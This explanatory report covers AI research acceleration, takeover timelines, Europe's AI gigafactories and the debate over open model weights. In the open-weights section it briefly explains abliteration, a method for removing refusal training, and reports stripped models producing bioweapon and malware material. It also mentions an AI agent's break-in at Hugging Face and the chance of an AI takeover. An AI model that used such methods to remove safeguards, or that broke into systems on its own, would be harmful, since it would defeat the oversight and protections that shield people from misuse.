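If compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. AI must therefore have multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

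Cotra calculates that if this speed-up feeds on itself, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her formula also shows how strongly a shortage of compute can hold research back. An estimate of 2.5 to 3 implies that compute accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress. On those assumptions, going from twice to four times the old pace would mean finding better methods 5.5 to 7 times as fast as originally. That would take 30 to 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI companies might manage this by running more copies of a better model, but those copies need compute too.

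Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

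OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports a similar trend. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

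A success rate can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%, so it makes more sense to extend the trend using the odds, meaning successes per failure. Those rose from about 0.3 to 0.85 in seven months. If they rose by the same factor twice more, the success rate would reach 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. OpenAI would then have agents that are reliable for half a day's work, which is useful but still far from running a research programme. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the progress, or started giving them harder ones, which would hide some of it.

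In September, OpenAI's agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI announced that month, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

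### Why six doublings don't make a superintelligence

The steepest trend comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

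If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would double six times in the eighteen months to May 2028, making models about 64 times as efficient as in late 2026. They would be nearly 150 times as efficient as the best human attempts. This would be a very narrow kind of superintelligence.

One difficulty is that the trend had lasted only about ten months, enough for roughly three doublings, and the calculation assumes that it continues for almost twice as long again. There is also a limit to how few experiments a model can run. If an expert needs 50 experiments to solve a problem and a model needs one, the model can become more efficient only by making that one smaller.

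Better choices also save only the compute that experiments use. Suppose that experiments make up half the cost of a research project, and the rest goes on large training runs, computer engineering and meetings. Making the experiments 64 times cheaper would then cut the total cost by about 49%. Halving the cost of experiments again would save less than 1% of the project's original cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly says that tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do the rest.

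Finally, a model that is superb at planning AI experiments may not outperform experts in medicine, law or diplomacy, as a superintelligence would have to. It could help build an AI that does. Whether that would happen within 18 months depends on how much compute, data and real-world practice it would take, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure.

### The case for a slower timetable

Erdil's doubts are largely about those other ingredients. He and his co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, explained them in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Besiroglu argued that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did farming, finance, transport and law, and all of them had to change together. In the same way, large numbers of cheap AI researchers would soon run short of chips, experiments, and experience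 with the many jobs that nobody has documented in a form a model can learn from.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread like earlier technologies such as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and ministries to be slow to adopt AI for important decisions too, and they consider much of this caution sensible.

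Narayanan adds, in a debate with Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, that AI may need slow contact with the world to learn in the first place. A self-driving car has to fail in real traffic before its developers can correct it, which takes time, and people don't like being test subjects. An AI that negotiates treaties or runs a hospital would face the same problem, with fewer chances to practise.

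Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an answer to Hinton by separating intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, a very clever system can do little harm if the people using it limit what it can reach, keep records of what it does and can undo its actions. Slow adoption gives them time to put these protections in place and learn from failures. AISI's decision to stop leaving internet access on by default is a small example of this working.

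The strongest reply is that AI companies can and do use their own models as soon as they have trained them, without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. Help Net Security reported that by September, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work. An intelligence explosion could happen largely inside a few companies, before most of the economy had finished adopting the previous year's models.

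Narayanan's speed limit may also be weaker for AI research than for cars. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt argued that researchers can check the results of much AI research quickly, so models can practise it without acting in the real world. He thought automating AI research could produce four or five years of progress in one. METR's November findings fit Greenblatt's view better than Erdil's, since METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so sceptics can't examine it.

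The sceptics still have good evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated, apparently starting in 2024, but cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of slowdown, because customers take time to find uses for a better model. Revenue growth is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do inside the company that built it.

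The short timetable has become more plausible during 2026, but a full loss of control by May 2028 still looks less likely than not. Even Christiano gives a takeover only about an even chance by late 2029, and only if companies go at full speed. Those odds would still be far too high for a government to ignore, and slow adoption may not lower them much. Even if hospitals refuse to use models they don't trust, a company that relies on its models to build and check their successors may find out too late that those models were untrustworthy.

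## Can Europe build the AI industry that Mensch argues for?

Europe can probably build part of it. Mistral already trains strong open-weight models, and many European manufacturers and hospitals could use AI well. But Europe buys its AI chips from American designers and is unlikely to replace them within Mensch's two years. Most of the public money for its largest planned data centres also depends on a budget that the EU's 27 governments have not agreed.

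### Who supplies Europe's AI

The EU relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). That figure covers far more than AI, and the dependence varies a lot between layers of the AI industry.

| Layer | Main suppliers today | What could replace them |
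|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD as designers, TSMC and Samsung as manufacturers | Nothing comparable soon |
| Power | Mostly European power stations and grids | No replacement needed, but faster grid connections |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often in rented European buildings | The planned gigafactories, Mistral's own sites and European cloud companies |
| Models | American companies for closed models, Chinese ones for most of the best open-weight models | Mistral |
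| Applications | American software companies, alongside European ones such as SAP and DeepL | More European software, and tools that manufacturers build on their own data |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Cytera (2026) writes in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* that the advanced processors Europe needs can only come from American companies such as Nvidia and AMD, and that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture most of them. Europe's ASML, Zeiss and imec supply some of what those manufacturers need, but none of the three makes finished AI chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the smallest circuits, the German company Zeiss makes the optics for those machines, and the Belgian institute imec develops new production methods.

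In June 2026 the Commission proposed doubling the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030, at an estimated cost of €120 billion, according to The National's *Making our own choices* (2026). Europe could reach that share by selling more chips for cars and industrial machines, where it is already strong, and still import every processor it uses to train AI. For its own planned data centres, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026).

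Power is the layer that foreigners control least, but new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws about 120 kilowatts. The EU's seven planned gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI, would hold a total of at least 600,000 processors. They would therefore need about one gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The EU uses about 300 gigawatts on average, so it could supply that much, but delivering well over 100 megawatts to a single site is harder. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and by then the grid operator had effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin.

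A data centre in Europe isn't necessarily under European control. Developers often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because long contracts with them pay back the investment sooner, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt.

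Europe is strongest in applications, although it is unclear how many of its businesses use AI. The European Commission put the share at 13.5% in its 2025 strategy for AI adoption, while von der Leyen said 37% in Dublin. Adoption has grown quickly, but the figures probably also come from surveys that asked different questions.

### Where Mistral stands

Mistral's best model is Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", which the company launched as a preview on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 5%, for each piece of text it processes, so it is much cheaper to run than if it used them all. Mistral reported that it was competitive with the world's strongest open-weight models and well ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe.

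Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October. *Le modèle français Mistral Large 4 passe en open source* (Boero, 2026) reports that by then Mistral claimed first place among the world's open models for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps on its own. Mistral also reported leading results in defensive cybersecurity.

These results put Mistral at or near the top of the open-weight models and level with its best Chinese rivals. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading American models, which are closed. Mistral reported beating frontier models in a few narrow skills, such as locating objects in an image, but it did not claim to lead overall. Three days after Large 4 came out, Mensch said that his company would catch up with the American giants within a few months, so he evidently didn't think it had done so yet.

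Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The leading American companies use many more. A gigafactory with 75,000 such processors could in principle do the same training in a little over three days, or use almost 19 times as much compute to train a model in two months.

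In February 2026, Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden. The loan it took out the following month was for 13,800 Nvidia processors at a site south of Paris. It aimed to have 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Europe by the end of 2027, about what one large gigafactory would need. Mistral controls its models and a growing share of its data centres, but it depends for processors on Nvidia, also one of its shareholders.

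### The gigafactories and who pays for them

Von der Leyen announced the EU's main investment programme, InvestAI, in Paris in February 2025. She said it would mobilise €200 billion in public and private money, of which companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion.

The programme set aside €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*, which reproduces a Commission announcement from December 2025. In Dublin, von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Most of the increase comes from the two extra sites, as the amount per site rose only from €4 billion for five sites to about €4.3 billion for seven.

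The €20 billion figure can still cause confusion because it was the total for five sites in the earlier plan and is now the private share for seven. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the other €20 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

Four of the sites would have at least 75,000 AI processors each and three would have at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan reports that a site with 100,000 processors would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU.

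The EU and the participating states support construction indirectly, by promising to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's promise can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the states must at least match it. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could promise to buy up to €680 million of computing time, and the states would then have to promise at least €680 million more. The private consortium would raise the whole €4 billion itself, but it would already have customers for €1.36 billion of computing time.

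This protects taxpayers if a consortium fails to finish its site. It also leaves investors with most of the risk, and they can't yet count on most of the promised public demand. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, from its budget to 2027. Another €4 billion is supposed to come from the 2028–2034 budget. If member states match both amounts, the total is the planned €10 billion, but without the new budget it is about €2 billion.

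The plan has stalled over that budget. Stanciuc reported on the morning of the Dublin meeting that the gigafactories were caught up in a dispute between member states over how much to spend on competitiveness. Countries that pay in more than they get back usually want a smaller budget, while others defend farm subsidies and aid for poorer regions. More money for AI has to come from higher contributions or cuts elsewhere. Martin, who hosted the meeting, was fighting cuts to farm subsidies that autumn, according to a NewsIreland.EU headline.

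The gigafactory project was already running late before the Dublin meeting. The Commission had planned to open formal bidding in early 2026 but did not do so until 30 July, and bids closed on 12 November, the day before the leaders met. The winners should be known in early 2027 and begin operations within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), a press release from the EU's supercomputing body. Euronews gave mid-2028 as the target. If everything goes to plan, the first gigafactories will open a few months before Mensch's two years run out, too late to do much to help a European company train a frontier model by then.

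### What the €500 billion would pay for

Von der Leyen's figure of at least €500 billion is much larger than those for InvestAI or the gigafactories because it is an estimate of need, not a funding goal, as EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) points out.

| Amount | Purpose | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | Up to five gigafactories (2025 plan) | Public and private investors | Replaced by the plan for seven |
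| €30 billion | Up to seven gigafactories | About one third public, two thirds private | About €1 billion firm from the EU, with member states expected to match it |
| €120 billion | Doubling the EU's share of the semiconductor market | Public and private investors | Estimated cost of a proposal |
| €200 billion | AI investment in general (InvestAI) | Mostly companies and investors | Goal announced in 2025 |
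| At least €500 billion | Technological sovereignty | Mostly companies and investors | Estimated need |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The €20 billion for gigafactories was part of the €200 billion, and the €500 billion probably includes much of what the smaller programmes would pay for.

Reports from Dublin disagreed on whether the €500 billion was for computing power alone. According to NewsIreland.EU's account from the end of November, von der Leyen said the money would also go into energy and into mining the rare minerals that chips need, and that most of it would come from the private sector.

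The Commission has proposed an entire EU budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Paying €500 billion from it would take about a quarter of the total, which no government would accept. The money would therefore have to come mainly from investors, and the EU's main role would be to make investing less risky. In late November the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to help close the investment gap, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). This may be the financing proposal that von der Leyen promised in Dublin.

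### The industrial AI envoy's blueprint

On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint for catching up. He had planned to report in March but brought forward an initial version because AI was advancing so fast, EUbusiness reported. He warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between November 2027 and May 2028, before the gigafactories are due to open.

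Snabe proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. They include raising Europe's computing capacity to 15% of the world total, strengthening its role in advanced semiconductors, and developing AI for preventive healthcare and precision farming. His six priority sectors are health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. To speed up progress, he wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

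The 15% target is not yet official EU policy. The blueprint is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026), and the Commission says it will now review the recommendations. NewsIreland.EU nonetheless describes the target as official policy, as does Cuomo's headline, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026). A group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former Commission vice-president, had already proposed the same share in September.

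Snabe agrees with Mensch on urgency and compute but puts more weight on using AI. NewsIreland.EU reported that he expects the society best at using AI responsibly to come out ahead, even if another region has more powerful models. On that view, Europe may gain more from factories using American models well than from having its own model that few factories use.

Snabe also has an interest in that conclusion, because he chairs Siemens, which sells software and automation to factories. In June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke his appointment, arguing that he could not be impartial, according to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026). The Commission said it had checked for conflicts beforehand. He is unpaid and agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai, according to the European Commission's *Commission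 appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Those suspensions do not address his interest in Siemens.

### How fast Europe would have to grow

Europe runs about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to both Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*. Tripling that share to 15% would require Europe's capacity to grow far more than threefold, because the rest of the world is building too.

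Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate covers sales, not the total in use, but the total will grow at about the same rate if sales keep growing this fast and few chips are retired.

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 is four years. World capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 39. Europe would have to grow three times as much, or about 117-fold. Spread over four years, that is

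2.5 × 3<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 3.3-fold a year

European capacity would have to double every seven months, compared with every nine months for the world. Europe would therefore have to install about 15% of all the capacity the world adds over those four years, starting from a share of about 5%.

World growth may well slow down, since chips, power and money are all limited.

| World growth per year | European growth needed per year | European growth needed over four years |
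|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 15-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 117-fold |

The gigafactories would contribute little. Stan reports that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute, but at Epoch's rate, world capacity would almost quadruple by mid-2028. If Europe doubled its capacity and built nothing else, its share would fall from 5% to about 2.5%.

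The same numbers allow a rough estimate of what €500 billion would buy. If €30 billion buys about as much capacity as Europe has now, €500 billion would add almost 17 times as much, bringing the total to nearly 18 times today's capacity. That would be enough for the 15% target if world capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, but far too little at Epoch's rate. Better chips would provide more capacity for the same money, while spending on minerals and energy would leave less for computing. The target looks out of reach by 2030 unless world growth slows sharply or private companies invest much more than von der Leyen's minimum.

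American companies could provide some of that investment. The 5% figure seems to count data centres by location, so a new Microsoft site in Spain would bring Europe closer to 15% without making it less dependent on Microsoft. The Centre for Future Generations suggests special zones with simpler permits, which would attract private investment without much public spending. This is probably the cheapest way to raise Europe's share, but Mensch wants data centres that Europeans control.

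### Should Europe buy foreign models instead?

It would be cheaper for Europe to buy the best foreign models and spend the money on using them in industry. Frontier models become outdated quickly, so if Europe trains one, it will have to keep paying to train new ones. A company that adapts a foreign model to its own machines can switch to a better model when one appears, and it keeps its data and its knowledge of its customers.

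Mensch's main reply is that foreign suppliers can stop selling, as Europeans found in June. The danger extends beyond the United States. NewsIreland.EU reports that China has also proposed export controls, which makes it riskier to rely on Chinese companies for the next good open-weight model. Von der Leyen has said that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral now sells Large 4 partly to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

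Europe doesn't need the world's best model to protect itself against a cut-off. If a European model is six months behind, companies that lose access to an American one are set back six months, which is unpleasant but bearable. Foreign suppliers would also have less to gain from threatening a cut-off. Europe could therefore use foreign models for everyday work and pay to keep a good European one in reserve. Mistral is close to filling this role. It would still need steady customers, because a reserve model that nobody pays to update soon falls too far behind to be useful.

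A reserve would also be affordable. The gigafactory plan costs about €50,000 per processor, including the rest of the site. At that price, the 4,000 processors that trained Large 4 would cost around €200 million. Salaries, data, failed experiments and the far larger cost of serving millions of users would be extra, but a competitive open-weight model doesn't require €500 billion. Catching up with the American leaders would cost much more, and AI-assisted research may be speeding them up.

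Cytera worries most that the gigafactories will lack paying users. Without them, he argues, a subsidised site would become an expensive public customer of American chip and software companies. The tender rules address this risk by letting consortia sign up the largest cloud companies as anchor customers, but the services those companies run there may not have to meet the site's sovereignty conditions, Open Future reports. Europe could then end up guaranteeing part of the income of a data centre that mainly serves Amazon's or Microsoft's customers. The rules do require a plan with deadlines for finding more European customers.

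Mensch proposes to solve the shortage of customers through public purchasing. This would probably work, but it would move the cost from the investment budget to the budgets of the ministries and hospitals that have to buy European.

Mensch has a weaker answer on chips. A European model trained on Nvidia processors in a European data centre still depends on an American company, and Washington could restrict exports of chips as it restricted access to models. But a chip restriction would take effect more slowly. Users lose a closed model the day its supplier blocks it, while chips already installed would keep working, usually for several years, although repairs and software updates may become difficult. Europe would have time to negotiate or find other suppliers, but Mistral would have trouble training larger models in the meantime.

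Cytera thinks Europe should support its existing strengths instead of trying to make everything itself, and judge each investment by whether it makes Europe "harder to bypass". The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the age of AI* similarly recommends treating digital sovereignty as leverage instead of self-sufficiency. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts consulted by the office identified Europe's large market, regulatory strength and industrial base as sources of leverage. They also wanted Europe to become better able to choose and control the frontier models it uses.

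The group around Aghion and Vestager would go further and have willing countries exploit Europe's control of parts of the supply chain, above all ASML's machines. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea can't make the most advanced processors without them, so a threat to withhold machines or servicing would be serious. It would also be hard to carry out. ASML makes a crucial part of its most advanced machines, the light source, in San Diego, and Washington could block its export in return. If chip production slowed, Mistral and the gigafactories, like everyone else, would have to wait for Nvidia processors.

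## Do Hinton and Mensch disagree on open models and regulation?

They disagree directly about open-weight models but only partly about regulation. Hinton has urged governments to keep the largest models closed, while Mensch's company, Mistral, became known for publishing its models' weights. Mensch opposed binding rules for models and later tried to delay them, but Mistral has signed an EU code of practice that covers much of what Hinton asks for.

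No report describes either man responding to the other in Dublin, so this comparison uses statements they made separately between 2023 and 2026. The older statements concern models much weaker than today's.

### Why Hinton wants large models closed

Hinton made his best-known remark on open models in Toronto on 9 February 2024, when he compared publishing big models to being able to "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported that he urged regulators to close off large language models to keep them out of the wrong hands. He has repeated the argument in later interviews, but there seems to be no detailed statement from 2026, so it is an assumption that he still holds exactly the same view.

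The comparison is mainly about cost. Most people who might want a nuclear bomb can't get the uranium or plutonium, and the expense of training similarly keeps most people from building a large AI model. The processors that trained Mistral Large 4 would cost around €200 million, far more than a criminal gang is likely to spend. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free. They can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

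Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and ban users, but someone running a downloaded model can leave out these controls. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can also undo. In a common method called abliteration, they compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, find the pattern associated with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it.

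Getting an open model without safeguards takes little skill. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) notes that thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice used public tools to strip the safeguards from open models by Meta and Google, and the models then produced material on biological weapons and malware. The test did not show that this material would help an attacker much.

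Finally, publication is irreversible. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can switch it off the same day, but Mistral could delete Large 4 only from its own pages, not the copies others had already downloaded.

These arguments are mostly about people misusing AI. Closing the weights would do less to prevent an AI takeover, because the most capable models, which would presumably attempt one first, are already closed.

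### Why Mensch wants them open

Mensch told TIME in 2024, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," and said he saw only benefits. His recent arguments are more about the risks of closed models.

In a July 2026 LinkedIn post, Mensch warned companies that suppliers of closed models store more and more data about how their customers work. He claimed that some AI laboratories have a record of "going after their most successful customers" with this information, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* adds that he advised businesses to train AI systems on their own internal work, which rivals and suppliers couldn't copy. A company can do this most fully if it has the model's weights.

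The American cut-off in June showed governments the same thing. Lambert and Xu (2026) noted a week later, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, that the order applied to foreign nationals anywhere. Running Anthropic's models in a European data centre would therefore not have helped, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

Mensch also makes a political argument. At an AI conference in Paris in 2026, he said that unless most people build on open source, a few companies will gain so much power that they start to resemble states. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the widely read American blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar case from a more neutral position. It argues that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights may determine whether people own the tool they depend on or use it on a company's terms.

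This is a difficulty for Hinton, who distrusts the same companies. In August 2026 he said that regulation could not be left to people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. If governments stop companies from releasing model weights, a handful of such people will keep control of the best models, and Europe would have to rely on American law to restrain most of them.

Mensch's case also has a weakness, because users can only partly inspect an open-weight model. They can test it as much as they like and look inside it while it runs, but they can't tell from its weights what text it learned from or whether someone trained it to misbehave in rare situations. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also release the training data and code. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science and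 society need this fuller openness.

Open weights also spread power less widely than open software does, because someone who downloads a model can use and adapt it but usually can't afford to train its successor. Only a few companies can, and Mistral wants to be one of them.

Mistral also released several closed models after partnering with Microsoft in 2024, and critics accused it of abandoning its principles, according to Fortune (2025). Mensch insisted that the company remained committed to open source. Mistral sells some models and gives others away, so openness is partly a way to win customers from larger rivals, though that doesn't make the argument for it wrong.

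### Misuse so far

Open-weight models have not caused a disaster of the kind Hinton fears. In an interview with *The Guardian* in autumn 2026, he said that AI could cause an accident comparable to Chernobyl that year or the next. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he meant events such as hackers using AI to cause a long blackout or paralyse the world's financial system for a week. He thought an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face that summer had already been a warning, and compared it to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

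That agent ran on a closed model, and so did the one in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Criminals and spies also use closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Both sides can cite this case, because keeping the weights private didn't stop the attackers from using Claude, but Anthropic could notice them, study their activity and ban their accounts. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines.

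Hinton's example of a new danger is a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers built cheaply with language models. At a conference in August, he explained that an ordinary worm looks for one known security flaw, while this one looks for new flaws as it spreads (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). A supplier could stop a worm that relied on a closed model by blocking its account, but could not stop one that brought its own open-weight model or found a copy on the machines it infected.

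Some supporters of open models are having doubts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had argued against a ban in June, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) at the end of October, after a flood of newly disclosed software flaws that people were calling "Black October". He wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and people often report flaws so that others can fix them, which AI also helps with. The disclosures show that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but not that open-weight models found them or that attackers gained more than defenders.

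An Astral Codex Ten essay favors waiting before banning open models. It argues that governments are bad at preparing for threats but react quickly once something goes wrong, and that hacking with open models will do visible, limited damage before it does anything catastrophic. Ministers could ban the models after the limited damage. The same reasoning fails for an AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would avoid giving a warning. The essay acknowledges that it may also fail for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that AI could become very helpful to terrorists before anyone attempted one.

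Hinton's side could reply that a ban after the first serious attack would stop the next model, but the weights of the one used in the attack would still be on thousands of hard drives.

### How far behind open models are

The time open models take to match closed ones gives defenders a chance to prepare. Astral Codex Ten puts this lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. But Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open models catch up within "only a few months".

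The six months help if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. A software company can do this by running the newest closed model over its own code, but hospitals and town councils often take longer than six months to install an update.

The six-month gap also suggests when the risk that concerns Hinton might arrive. Claude Mythos 5 was able to attack real software projects by July 2026. If the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar skills would be released around January 2027, a few weeks before the EU leaders discuss AI again at Alden Biesen, and people could remove its safeguards. This is only an extrapolation, but Astral Codex Ten also reports that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year of August 2026.

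The first such model may well be Chinese. Lambert's lecture lists ten key open-weight releases from the start of 2025 to August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI. The two Mistral models on the full list are from 2023, but Lambert gave the lecture a week before Mistral published the weights of Large 4.

Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that American companies were adopting Chinese open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI capability. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, can still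 sell access and subscriptions after it publishes the weights. Moonshot is too short of hardware to serve every customer itself, so widespread use of the published models also gives it influence it couldn't otherwise get.

This weakens the case for a purely European restriction. If the EU stopped Mistral from publishing its best models, European hackers would download Kimi instead, and European companies that wanted an open model would become more dependent on China. Hinton's proposal would achieve little unless at least China and the US agreed to it. Agreement may be possible, because criminals can use open models to attack Chinese banks too.

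Some proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, accepts that release is irreversible and recommends doing it in stages, with help for defenders along the way. It also proposes research into whether developers can leave dangerous abilities out of an otherwise capable model. Leaving them out would be the best outcome for both men, but it may be hard to do for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

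Fei-Fei Li, who spoke alongside Hinton in August, made her own nuclear comparison. She argued that "open or closed" is too crude a choice, because governments let physicists publish most of their research but tightly control uranium. Hinton could agree with all of that and still want model weights tightly controlled, because he sees them as the equivalent of uranium.

### What the AI Act requires

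The EU's AI Act has already partly settled the question. It gives makers of open models fewer duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as having systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
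| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attacks | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use. The exemption makes sense for small models, because their users can find out much of what the documentation would tell them.

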